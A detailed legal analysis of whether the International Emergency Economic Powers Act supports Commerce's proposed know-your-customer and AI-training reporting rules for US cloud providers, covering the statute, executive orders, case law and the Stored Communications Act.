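# Whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act can support know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

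## What would the cloud rules require, and what law do they rest on?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President control transactions involving foreign-held property after declaring a national emergency. Presidents have used it mostly for sanctions, such as freezing a foreign official's bank account or forbidding trade with a hostile government. Since 2021, two administrations have also tried to use it to make American cloud companies establish and record who their foreign customers are, much as banks must. This kind of requirement is called a know-your-customer (KYC) rule.

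The rules would cover companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. In January 2021 the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) directed the Commerce Department to write a KYC rule for these companies. Three years later, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Neither document cites a statute that Congress wrote for cloud providers, so the rules depend on how much IEEPA authorizes.

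### How IEEPA works

Before using IEEPA's powers, the President must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how such an emergency begins, continues from year to year and ends. The President may use IEEPA's powers only against the threat declared.

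Once the President has declared a national emergency under the Act, he or she may investigate, regulate, block or prohibit many kinds of dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and may demand records of those dealings. The need for a foreign interest in the property, called the foreign-interest requirement, is a major limit on these powers.

The penalties are heavy, even though a violation might be only a paperwork failure. The civil penalty is up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce's proposed rule, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would apply the same penalties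 to cloud providers.

Ordinary regulatory statutes usually name an industry, assign it to an agency and give the agency a standard to apply. Congress created bank KYC this way in 2001, when it directed the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying people who open accounts. That duty lasts until Congress repeals it. IEEPA, by contrast, names no industry and gives its powers to the President, who then delegates them. It contains no standard for how cloud providers sign up customers, and its powers lapse when the emergency ends.

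### From the 2015 emergency to the proposed rule

The cloud rules rest on a national emergency that President Obama declared on 1 April 2015, in Executive Order 13694, over significant malicious cyber activity from abroad (the cyber emergency). The order used the emergency in the conventional way, to freeze the property of people responsible for attacks.

President Trump signed Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It directed "additional steps" to deal with the emergency declared in 2015, and did not declare a new one. According to the order, foreign hackers rent American servers for their operations, then move to replacement servers and destroy the evidence before investigators can get information through legal process. Foreign resellers of American cloud services make the hackers even harder to trace.

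The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose two sets of regulations. One would make providers verify the identity of foreign persons who obtain accounts. The other would create "special measures", a power to restrict accounts linked to particular foreign persons or countries. The Trump administration also delegated to Commerce all the IEEPA powers needed to carry out the order, and described the order as authority "to impose record-keeping obligations with respect to foreign transactions". That wording matters legally because it presents customer verification as record-keeping about foreign dealings, which IEEPA allows, rather than as general regulation of the cloud industry.

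Commerce missed the deadline. In September 2021 it issued an advance notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), to ask the public how to proceed, and received 21 comments. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. As the Bureau of Industry and Security summarized it, section 4.2(c) required Commerce to mandate a report whenever a foreign person uses an American provider to train a large AI model that could be used in malicious cyber activity. Section 4.2(d) required Commerce to make providers ensure that their foreign resellers also verify customers.

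The proposed rule of 29 January 2024 combined all of this, and Commerce took comments on it until 29 April 2024. According to the proposal, the two orders draw on the Constitution and federal laws, including IEEPA, the National Emergencies Act and section 301 of title 3 of the US Code, which lets a President delegate functions to officials. Commerce therefore has only the powers the orders delegated to it, and the orders could delegate only the powers IEEPA gives the President during a valid emergency.

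### Who would have to comply

Any US person that offers an IaaS product would count as a provider, whatever its size and even if it only resells someone else's servers. Commerce left out the foreign subsidiaries of US companies after some commenters objected that covering them would exceed Order 13984, but the rules would still cover foreign branches.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reads "IaaS product" broadly, to include free trials, content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution. It excludes domain name registration because the customer gets no computing resource. The Bureau estimated that the rules would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The range is wide because the upper figure assumes that every telecommunications reseller in the country might also resell cloud services, which the Bureau thought unlikely.

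"US person" here covers citizens, permanent residents, entities organized under US law and anyone located in the United States. A Russian citizen would count as a US person while renting a server from a hotel room in New York, but not while renting one from Moscow.

### One sign-up, step by step

Each provider would have to keep a written Customer Identification Program that sets out how it identifies customers and verifies the foreign ones. Suppose a small animation studio, incorporated in Delaware, wants to rent servers. One founder, who lives in Texas, owns 60 percent. Another, a Brazilian citizen in São Paulo, owns 30 percent. An employee in Canada, who has no say in running the studio, owns the remaining 10 percent.

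The provider must first determine whether the studio and all its "beneficial owners" are US persons. A beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25 percent of it. The studio, a Delaware company, is a US person, and so is the founder in Texas. The employee in Canada holds less than 25 percent and has no control, so that stake doesn't count. But the founder in São Paulo is a foreign beneficial owner, so the rule covers the studio's account even though the studio is an American company.

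The provider must next collect that founder's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, and the locations from which the studio will use the service. It must also record the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access. The draft lists these access records among the things to obtain before opening an account, but nobody has used the account by then, so the provider would presumably have to keep logging after it opens. Order 13984 had also called for national identification numbers, but Commerce dropped them as unduly burdensome.

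The provider must verify the person's identity before opening the account. It may use documents, other methods or both, as long as it can form a "reasonable belief" about who the person is. For cases where verification fails, its program must specify when to refuse the account, when to allow restricted use while checks continue, and when to close the account. The provider must keep the records for at least two years after the account is closed or last used.

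If both founders lived in Texas, the rule would stop applying once the provider had established this, unless the studio later took on a foreign beneficial owner or resold part of the account to a foreign person. But the provider would have to ask to find this out. A box marked "I am a US person" would not be enough, because a foreign hacker would tick it too, and the draft requires reasonable diligence to find the true identity of anyone who makes that claim. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, likewise treats sorting foreign from US customers as the first thing a program must be able to do.

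The rule is not entirely clear about how much information providers must collect from Americans. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its explanation that providers would collect the minimum data from all prospective customers and verify only the foreign ones. But the rule's text lists those data only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. For all customers, it requires enough identifying information for the provider to determine who is a US person.

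The difference may be small in practice. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that verifying foreigners accurately would probably force providers to collect and retain information from every customer. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer and communications companies, argued that Commerce has no authority to demand records of transactions involving only US persons. CCIA's objection concerns the foreign-interest requirement, since the provider must question the two Texans before anyone can tell whether a foreigner is involved.

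### Resellers and yearly certification

A provider would also be responsible for its foreign resellers. It could deal only with those that keep their own Customer Identification Programs, and it would have to give Commerce a copy of any reseller's program within ten days of a request. If it knew that a reseller had not corrected a problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. Commerce may have little direct power over a hosting company in, say, Cyprus, so the draft relies on the company's contract with its American supplier.

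The provider would certify its program to Commerce every year. The certification would cover the tools used to verify customers and detect malicious activity, the number of customers, the number and locations of foreign beneficial owners, a list of foreign resellers, and the number of foreign customers' accounts that remain unverified. Commerce could then inspect the program, carry out compliance assessments at its discretion, and request an audit. Steptoe warned that Commerce could find a program inadequate even if it met the precise requirements, should it fail to address the particular risks of the provider's business.

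A provider could ask Commerce to exempt it from the identification duties if it set up a program to detect and deter abuse of its services, with warning signs to watch for, staff training and senior oversight. The exemption would not cover the reports on AI training.

### Reports on AI training

Providers would have to file those reports within 15 days of a covered transaction, or within 15 days of knowing that one had taken place. A transaction is covered if it could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that such a transaction took place, and Commerce may infer that awareness if the provider deliberately avoided the facts. In one of the draft's examples, a US company invests in a foreign firm partly through computing credits and has reason to believe that the firm will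 use them to train such a model.

The report would identify the customer, give the training run's estimated number of computing operations, start and end dates, and hardware, and describe the security around the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). A foreign reseller would report to its American supplier within 15 days, and the supplier would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

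The draft does not specify which models are large enough to be covered. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules it could revise as technology changed. Providers therefore had to comment on the draft without knowing how far the duty would extend.

### The power to restrict a customer or a country

Special measures would let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit accounts or put conditions on them. The Secretary could act against a foreign person with a pattern of obtaining American cloud services for malicious activity or of offering services that others use for it. The Secretary could also act against foreign persons in a whole country if there were reasonable grounds to conclude that a significant number of people there did either. Before acting, the Secretary would have to consult other departments and weigh the competitive harm to American providers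 and the effect on legitimate business. A measure would last up to 365 days and could be extended.

Commerce's documents are inconsistent about when a measure would take effect. The explanation says a determination would take effect 30 days after publication, but the rule's text says providers would not have to act until 180 days after the determination. Order 13984 has a separate 180-day period that runs from the final regulations.

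Special measures resemble ordinary sanctions, in which officials identify a target, state their grounds and cut off dealings with it. Customer identification would apply to every foreign customer, without requiring any prior suspicion. It is therefore the more unusual use of IEEPA, although a ban on all of a country's customers would harm them far more than an identification requirement would.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

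The proposal appears to be still pending, so the duties described above are not binding. AGORA listed it as proposed and not finalized in a copy collected on 18 March 2025. VoveID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, an identity-checking vendor's guide that seems to date from 2026, still treats the final rule as forthcoming. No final rule or withdrawal has come to light as of 5 December 2026.

The part on AI training has a weaker legal basis. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls that order "now-repealed". The revocation did not by itself withdraw the proposed rule, but it removed the instruction on which the training reports were based. Commerce might try to base them on Order 13984 instead, since that order also aims to deter foreign hackers from using American servers, but this argument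 looks weak. Order 13984 never mentions AI, and its verification section concerns who the customer is, whereas a training report would tell the government what an identified customer is doing.

The duty on foreign resellers is more likely to survive. Order 13984 already calls for procedures to verify any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", which could cover a reseller's customers. Both points are inferences from the wording of the orders, and a new order could settle either.

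Order 13984 is presumably still in force. It predates Order 14110 and does not depend on it, and no revocation is known as of December 2026.

Commerce has meanwhile acted on remote computing under a different body of law. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows the chips will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

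The November rule amends the export control regulations. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau concluded in 2009 that those regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. That position may help explain why the orders of 2021 and 2023 relied on IEEPA. The new rule does not replace the older proposal, because it applies only above a very high threshold of computing power. One cheap American server rented by a hacker under a false name falls far below that threshold.

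## Does IEEPA reach a US company checking its own customers?

To require American cloud providers to identify their customers, Commerce needs a power that IEEPA grants. The Act's powers are set out in 50 U.S.C. § 1702, *Presidential authorities*. The cloud rules depend mainly on section 1702(a)(1)(B), which covers dealings in foreign-held property, and section 1702(a)(2), which covers records of those dealings. No court appears to have ruled on the cloud rules, so the answer has to come from the Act's text and from rulings on its other uses.

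### Renting a server as a dealing in foreign property

Section 1702(a)(1)(B) has four requirements, and the government has to meet all of them. The President must be taking one of the listed actions, such as to "investigate", "regulate", "direct and compel" or "prohibit". The action must be directed at a dealing in property, which includes acquiring it, using it and any "transactions involving" it. The property must be something "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". And either the person dealing in the property or the property must be subject to US jurisdiction.

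An American provider meets the jurisdiction test. The duty can fall on an American company, as it does under ordinary sanctions, when a US bank has to freeze a foreign official's account. Requiring a company to identify a customer before selling to them also "regulates" the sale in the everyday sense of the word, though the Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 bears on how broadly "regulate" can be read.

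The foreign interest is harder to establish. If a physicist in Munich rents a server in Virginia, the provider owns the machine, but the physicist has paid for a right to use it and owns the files on it. The payment, the right and the files could each be property in which a foreign national has an interest, since "any interest" is broader than ownership. The physicist has no right to the server yet at sign-up, but IEEPA lists "acquisition" among the dealings it covers, so obtaining the right should count.

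This argument is weaker for some of the products that Commerce wants to cover. A free trial gives the user a right to use a server for a while. But the proposal also covers domain name resolution, the service that turns a website's name into a numerical address. Someone in Munich whose browser looks up a website pays nothing and gets back a numerical address, and it is hard to say what property they have acquired.

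Courts enforce the word "property" in IEEPA. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mix users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot trace it. North Korean hackers had laundered money through it, and the Treasury relied partly on the same cyber emergency that supports the cloud rules. Six users sued, and in Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury (2024) the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers because the programs at issue were not property. The court reasoned that nobody could own them, alter them or keep anyone else from using them.

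A rented server, by contrast, has an owner who can lock a customer out, so Van Loon leaves ordinary cloud accounts within IEEPA's reach. But the case suggests that a court would decide for itself whether something is property, even if it fits Commerce's definition of an IaaS product.

### Keeping records and checking identities

Section 1702(a)(2) lets the President require "any person" to keep a full record of a transaction covered by section 1702(a)(1), and to hand over complete information about it "either before, during, or after the completion thereof". The President may also require records and information about property in which a foreign national has or has had an interest, or as "otherwise necessary to enforce" section 1702(a)(1).

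This wording suits Commerce well. "Any person" includes an American company that nobody suspects of anything, and "before" seems to allow questions at sign-up.

But the President may use the records clause only "in exercising the authorities granted by paragraph (1)". The clause supports the power over foreign-held property and cannot replace it. The proposed rule would also require much more than recordkeeping, since a provider would have to verify what a customer claims, turn away some customers it cannot verify, and drop a reseller that fails to correct a known problem. A duty to keep a full record of a sale doesn't obviously include a duty to refuse the sale. To require refusals, Commerce has to rely on "regulate" or "direct and compel" in section 1702(a)(1)(B), and so has to meet the foreign-interest requirement.

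### Is this a sanction at all?

The law firm Freshfields raised a more basic objection the day after President Trump signed Order 13984. It called the order "pretty far from the paradigmatic exercise of the President's sanctions power" and predicted serious legal challenges. In its view, the order was really about imposing a new requirement on one area of domestic commerce. It compared the rules to anti-money-laundering rules, calling them "anti-cloud laundering". The firm saw strong arguments that a President cannot create a new area of law by executive order, especially under the sanctions power.

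As Freshfields says, requiring US cloud providers to check their own customers is an unusual use of IEEPA. That alone doesn't make it unlawful, because section 1702 never mentions sanctions and the powers it lists go beyond freezing assets and banning transactions. Freshfields's comment is short and doesn't analyze the wording of that list.

The Act's history also supports the objection. IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War law. Horowitz and Check recount in *TikTok v. Trump and the Uncertain Future of National Security-Based Restrictions* that President Roosevelt sought emergency powers under that law in 1933 to fight the Great Depression, and suspended all transactions at every American bank for four days. The older Act, as it stands in the U.S. Code, lets the President regulate payments through "any banking institution" without requiring foreign involvement,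 while the matching clause in IEEPA covers such payments only "to the extent that" they involve a foreign interest.

When Congress wrote IEEPA in 1977, it took a power broad enough to control a domestic industry and required a foreign interest for its use. This requirement doesn't defeat a rule about foreign customers, but it makes any part of the rule that burdens accounts with no foreign interest harder to defend. In *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (2025), Massey, a Marine Corps lawyer, similarly describes IEEPA as a power over foreign transactions and finds a gap in federal law for AI investment inside the United States that involves no foreign party. The article doesn't analyze the cloud rule.

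President Biden's Order 14110 also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct domestic industry for national defense, to make developers of powerful AI models report on their training and safety tests. In 2024, Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned whether that was legal. The Institute for Law and AI's memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* found that the order's use of IEEPA had been "considerably less controversial".

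That finding is only weak evidence that the cloud rules are lawful. The memorandum called the public arguments against using the Defense Production Act "legally dubious", so by its own account controversy was a poor guide to the merits. It also declined to estimate how any of the powers it surveyed would fare in court, because too much would depend on the details. The cloud rule may have drawn little controversy simply because it was only a proposal and was aimed at foreign customers, while Commerce was already collecting reports from American AI developers by January 2024.

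### An American start-up, a German physicist and a foreign reseller

The arguments for and against IEEPA authority differ most over customers who turn out to be American. For example, a start-up in Ohio might have two American founders and no foreign investors. The provider has to ask questions to establish this, and the answers show that no foreigner has an interest in the account.

Commerce could defend the questions as "otherwise necessary to enforce" its control over foreign customers, because foreign hackers would claim to be American. The reply, essentially CCIA's objection, is that section 1702(a)(1)(B) gives the President no power over the start-up's account, so there is nothing to enforce against it.

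Commerce seems to have the better argument for requiring a brief check at sign-up. If the final rule also made the provider keep the founders' details for years after establishing that they are American, Commerce would have a much weaker argument for that requirement.

The physicist in Munich is the easiest case. A foreign national is acquiring from an American company the right to use a computer, which satisfies even a narrow reading of the foreign-interest requirement. Section 1702 doesn't require the government to suspect the physicist of anything. In one respect, the proposed rule covers less than the statute seems to allow. It would no longer require verification if the physicist moved to Boston, although they would still be a foreign national under IEEPA.

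The rule may exceed IEEPA's authority when it applies to company accounts. It would cover an American company with a foreign beneficial owner, even one who controls the company without holding any shares. Suppose a Canadian in Toronto runs an Ohio software company for a salary. The company rents the servers, and the manager controls the account but has no obvious property interest in it. A foreign shareholder is a closer case. Shareholders don't normally own their company's property, but IEEPA's phrase "any interest" might be broad enough to include a large stake.

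Suppose a hosting company in Singapore rents thousands of servers from an American provider and resells them to clients it won't name. The foreign-interest requirement is easier to meet here than with the start-up, even though the government knows far less about who is using the machines. The Singapore company is foreign and has an interest in every server it rents, even if the client using it lives in Texas. Commerce can therefore argue that it may set conditions on the American provider's contract with that company, including that the company identify its clients.

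If the US company also rents out its own servers in Singapore, IEEPA gives Commerce no clear basis for demanding the names of clients who use only those servers.

### Messages and publications

Even where a foreigner has an interest, section 1702(b) bars the President from regulating or prohibiting, "directly or indirectly", either personal communications that transfer nothing of value or the import and export of "information or informational materials", such as films, photographs and news wire feeds. The exemption for personal communications dates from 1977. Congress added the one for informational materials in 1988, after US officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and extended it to any format or medium in 1994.

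These exemptions matter for cloud computing because courts have used them to block a ban on internet hosting. In September 2020 Commerce, acting under a different IEEPA emergency, published five bans on business dealings with TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The first would have removed the app from American app stores. Others would have stopped American companies from providing it with hosting or content delivery, services the proposed cloud rule would also cover.

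In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban hours before it was due to take effect. The government argued that it was only regulating deals between businesses. The court answered that IEEPA's exemptions also forbid indirect regulation, and that the bans would stop Americans from sharing videos and messages. The government also argued that the exemption for personal communications didn't cover users' messages because they have value to TikTok. The court replied that even a letter has value to the mail carrier, so this reading would leave the exemption with nothing to protect.

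A month later, three people who earned money from their TikTok videos won an order against all five bans in *Marland v. Trump* (2020). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania relied only on the exemption for informational materials. It considered what the bans would do and treated their purpose as irrelevant. In December, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia extended its own order in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) to the remaining bans. These were preliminary rulings about who would probably win. President Biden rescinded the TikTok executive order in June 2021, before any appeals court decided the question.

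A customer check is much milder than a ban. Suppose a newspaper in Warsaw hosts its website on American servers. Under the cloud rule, it would have to show who runs it, and could then publish whatever it liked. Both courts accepted that a rule can affect publications too remotely to count as regulating them. They discussed Walsh v. Brady (1991), in which a man wanted to travel to Cuba to arrange imports of political posters. The appeals court upheld the travel restrictions, deferring to the Treasury's view that travel was too "tangential" to the import of the posters. Checking the newspaper's identity looks closer to those restrictions than to shutting down TikTok.

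The case would be harder if the publisher were a dissident in Tehran who could not safely give anyone their name, because the check might then work as a ban. Commerce could answer that the rule applies to every kind of customer and has nothing to do with publishing, but a court that looks at effects, as the Pennsylvania court did, might not accept this.

Special measures are more open to legal challenge. If the Secretary of Commerce barred everyone in a country from American cloud accounts, newspapers and video sites there would lose their American hosting, much as TikTok would have.

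Much rented computing has nothing to do with publishing. In *Marland* the court drew on an earlier appeals ruling, *United States v. Amirnazmi*, under which the exemption protects mass-produced materials but not those made to order for one buyer. A simulation that runs on rented servers for a single engineering firm seems closer to made-to-order material. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes, however, that nobody has settled whether sending an AI model's weights abroad falls within the exemptions.

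Private messages raise a similar problem. Someone in Warsaw who rents a small server to run their own email would have to pass the customer check before using it to write to friends. The messages themselves carry nothing of value, and the reasoning about the mail carrier suggests that the rental fee would not remove the protection. Even so, the check may be too remote from any particular message to count as regulating it.

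That reasoning may not last. Horowitz and Check call the court's logic partly unstable and argue that treating social media data as having no value "severely misaligns" with how companies trade in it. If a later court agreed and read the exemption more narrowly, Commerce would have more room to regulate services that carry messages.

### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act may forbid part of the rule even if IEEPA allows it. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, argue that providers cannot lawfully file the reports on AI training. Richard Salgado formerly directed law enforcement and information security at Google, and Robert Litt was general counsel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

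The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars certain providers from giving the government information about their customers without legal process, such as a subpoena, court order or warrant. The exceptions are narrow and include the customer's consent and emergencies that threaten life. The ban covers anyone who offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. Commerce's definition of IaaS overlaps so closely with this description that the Act seems to prohibit the reports the rule would require.

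Commerce could reply that IEEPA is also an Act of Congress, and that its records clause lets the President require reports from "any person". Salgado and Litt argue that IEEPA, a general law from the 1970s, does not override a later and more specific statute, and that Congress could have written an exception for declared emergencies but did not.

Later amendments support them. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 amended section 1702 and also gave the Stored Communications Act its exception for threats to life. Congress was therefore working on both laws at once, but it made no exception for reports under IEEPA.

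Under section 1702(a)(3) of IEEPA, no one is liable in court for what they do in good faith under the Act or its regulations. A provider that filed a report on a customer might use this as a defense if the customer sued, but the defense would not give Commerce the power to demand the report.

The conflict doesn't affect most of the customer-identification duties, because the 1986 Act restricts giving records to the government, and providers would keep the identification records themselves. Investigators could obtain them with a subpoena or warrant. Commerce's inspections and audits could still conflict with the Act if officials asked to see individual customers' files.

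For the training reports, consent may be the easiest way to resolve the conflict. Commerce could require providers to get each foreign customer to agree to the disclosure at sign-up. Customers would surely argue that their consent is not real if they must give it to get an account. According to Salgado and Litt, Commerce did not acknowledge the conflict in the proposal or its accompanying explanation.

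## Can an emergency declared in 2015 support a new rule?

Even if IEEPA's wording covers customer checks, the cloud rules need a valid emergency and must address the threat that prompted it. The cyber emergency President Obama declared in April 2015 is still in force, but opponents could argue that an emergency this old is no longer a real one, or that parts of the rules do not address the original threat.

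### How an emergency stays in force

Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the President renews it. To renew it, the President must publish a notice and send it to Congress during the 90 days before that date. The Act doesn't limit the number of renewals.

Congress can end an emergency too, but this has become much harder since 1976. The National Emergencies Act originally let the two houses do it by a concurrent resolution, which the President cannot veto. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule executive decisions without giving the President a chance to veto, so Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution. The President can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of each house.

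House leaders can also prevent a vote. In April 2025 the Senate passed a joint resolution to end an emergency that President Trump had used to impose tariffs on Canada. The Act sets deadlines, in calendar days, for each house to vote on such a resolution. But in March the House had adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for this purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025).

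Presidents have renewed the cyber emergency every year since 2016, for a total of eleven renewals. The table lists the three latest renewals and the orders that added to the emergency. Its sources are the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), the White House's 2025 notice, and, for 2024, Digital Policy Alert's *President adopted order on continuation of the national emergency*.

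| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 December 2016 | Order 13757 takes additional steps |
| 19 January 2021 | Order 13984 calls for the cloud KYC rule |
| 30 October 2023 | Order 14110 calls for reports on AI training (revoked 20 January 2025) |
| 26 March 2024 | Renewal |
| 16 January 2025 | Order 14144 updates the criteria for sanctions |
| 27 March 2025 | Renewal |
| 6 June 2025 | Order 14306 takes additional steps |
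| 24 March 2026 | Renewal for one year beyond 1 April 2026 |

The 2026 notice describes Order 14110 as revoked but does not describe Order 13984 that way. This is good evidence that Order 13984, the order behind the KYC rule, was still in force in March 2026. The President must renew the emergency again by 1 April 2027 to continue it.

### Can a permanent problem be an emergency?

IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat". Foreign hackers have attacked American networks throughout the cyber emergency and are unlikely to stop. Opponents can argue that a threat this persistent is no longer unusual, and that Congress has had plenty of time to pass a KYC law for cloud providers, as it did for banks.

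The Act's history gives this objection some support. The House Committee on International Relations wrote in its report on the bill, *Trading With the Enemy Act* (1977), that emergencies are "rare and brief, and are not to be equated with normal, ongoing problems". The committee wanted Presidents to end an emergency once the facts behind it had passed, and not to keep it in force for other purposes.

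The committee had seen new programs attached to an old emergency. President Truman declared an emergency in 1950 over the Korean War. In 1968 President Johnson relied on it to restrict American companies' investments abroad, though those restrictions had little to do with Korea, and in 1977 it still supported the embargo on Cuba. The cloud rules also rely on an old emergency, but they are aimed at the kind of hacking that led President Obama to declare it.

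The same report also helps Commerce because it shows that the committee considered and rejected a fixed time limit on emergencies. The committee wanted Presidents to have enough flexibility to handle unforeseen events. Congress also did not clearly require a new declaration for each new measure. C. Fred Bergsten, a Treasury official, told the committee that a President should have to proclaim a new emergency for any "new application" of the powers, and he believed that the bill required this. But section 1701(b) of IEEPA, as enacted, requires a new declaration only for a "new threat", so a new measure against the old threat does not seem to need one.

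Scholars disagree about whether long emergencies are a problem. In *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) cite Patrick Thronson among those who argue that later decisions by courts and Congress have turned IEEPA into a source of unchecked executive power. On the other side is Kim Lane Scheppele, who argues that statutes like IEEPA have made emergencies a normal part of the legislative process. Some experts also consider the yearly renewals pro forma. The cyber emergency fits that description, since the 2025 and 2026 notices justify continuing it in the same single sentence.

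The government's best reply is that the threat has grown. When President Biden signed Order 14144, he told Congress in the White House's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025) that the threat was "growing and evolving", citing ransomware and break-ins at critical infrastructure. IEEPA does not require a threat to be new or sudden, so a years-old problem could still be extraordinary because of its scale.

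Long emergencies are also normal under the Act. Casey and colleagues count 69 emergencies that Presidents had declared under IEEPA by January 2024, 39 of which were still in force. Many last nearly a decade, and the first, over the hostages Iran took in 1979, has never ended. If age alone invalidated an emergency, many long-standing sanctions would lose their legal basis along with the cloud rules, so judges have a strong reason to avoid that conclusion.

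A weaker reply is that Congress has accepted the cyber emergency by leaving it in place. Congress did not try to end any IEEPA emergency until 2023, and it has often directed Presidents to use the Act for sanctions. But ending an emergency can take a two-thirds vote in both houses, so inaction is weak evidence of what a majority wants. Congress may also approve of freezing hackers' bank accounts but not of checking the identity of every foreign cloud customer.

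### Would a court review the emergency?

A court is unlikely to decide whether hacking is still an emergency. Judges tend to treat this as a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to elected officials or that courts have no workable standard for answering. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals has said that courts owe "unique deference" to the executive's finding of an unusual and extraordinary threat. In a case about foreign access to American technology, a district court held that it could not question such a finding at all.

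Courts are more willing to review the actions a President takes under an emergency than the declaration itself. United States v. Yoshida International (1975) concerned a temporary import surcharge that President Nixon imposed during a balance-of-payments crisis. The appeals court said it would not normally review the declaration of an emergency but would "not hesitate" to review the actions taken in response. It upheld the surcharge under IEEPA's predecessor because the surcharge was reasonably related to the crisis.

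The U.S. Court of International Trade drew a similar distinction in V.O.S. Selections v. United States, its tariff ruling of 28 May 2025, which the government reprinted in its Supreme Court petition, *Trump v. VOS* (2025). Section 1701 lets the President use IEEPA only to "deal with" the declared threat and not "for any other purpose". The court held that it could review whether a President had met that condition, rejecting the government's argument that no court could. It reasoned that Congress did not make the powers available whenever the President "finds" or "determines" that the condition holds. It added that Congress should not have to pass a second law, probably over a veto, to enforce limits it has already enacted.

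The trade court said it would not ask whether the emergency was genuine. It also did not decide whether trade deficits that had lasted for years could be an "unusual and extraordinary threat", because it struck down the tariffs based on them for other reasons. A challenger could therefore still argue that hacking has become a permanent condition, but a judge would have to go further than the trade court did to accept that argument.

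### Do the cloud rules "deal with" hacking?

In V.O.S. Selections, twelve states challenged tariffs that President Trump had imposed on Canada, Mexico and China over drug trafficking and other crime. The government argued that the tariffs dealt with the problem by pressuring those countries to crack down. The trade court held that "deal with" requires a direct link between the measure and the problem. A dam deals with flooding by holding back a river, but a tariff on lawful goods doesn't stop a trafficker. The court reasoned that if pressure were enough, a President could justify almost any use of IEEPA.

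The government also suggested that the tariffs would deter smugglers from hiding drugs in lawful shipments. The court found no basis for this in the tariff orders, which described a general failure to stop trafficking. Under the court's approach, the government has to justify a measure by the threat the President described.

This reasoning would not bind a court hearing a challenge to the cloud rules, because the trade court is a specialized trial court. On appeal, the Federal Circuit and then the Supreme Court, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), ruled against the tariffs based on the meaning of "regulate" rather than "deal with". But the trade court's opinion analyzes "deal with" in detail, and another judge might well follow it.

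Customer verification should pass the test. Suppose a hacker in Minsk wants to rent a server in Virginia to attack a hospital, the kind of attack that Order 13984 describes. Under the proposed rule, the hacker would need an identity that passes a check, and the provider would have records for investigators to obtain. The rule would act directly on the hacker's access to the server, without pressuring anyone else to solve the problem.

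A hacker could evade the rule by using a stolen passport or by renting a server in Finland from a Finnish company. That is a serious criticism of the policy, but the trade court declined to judge whether the tariffs were wise or likely to work, and a court following it would treat the cloud rule the same way.

In Regan v. Wald (1984), which the trade court cited with approval, the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel to Cuba. The restrictions were meant to keep hard currency from the Cuban government, and they applied even to travelers who posed no threat themselves. The case would therefore help the government respond if opponents also pointed out that nearly all foreign customers are harmless.

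The reports on AI training have a looser link to hacking. Suppose a company in Jakarta rents American servers to train a large model. The provider would report the training run to Commerce, but the report would not stop it. For the report to help prevent an attack, the model would have to be useful for hacking, someone would have to plan to use it that way, and officials would have to act on the information in time.

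Commerce could reply that IEEPA lets the President "investigate" as well as prohibit, and that an investigation has to start with information. The draft also covers only models with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. This might be enough under the "reasonable relation" standard in Yoshida.

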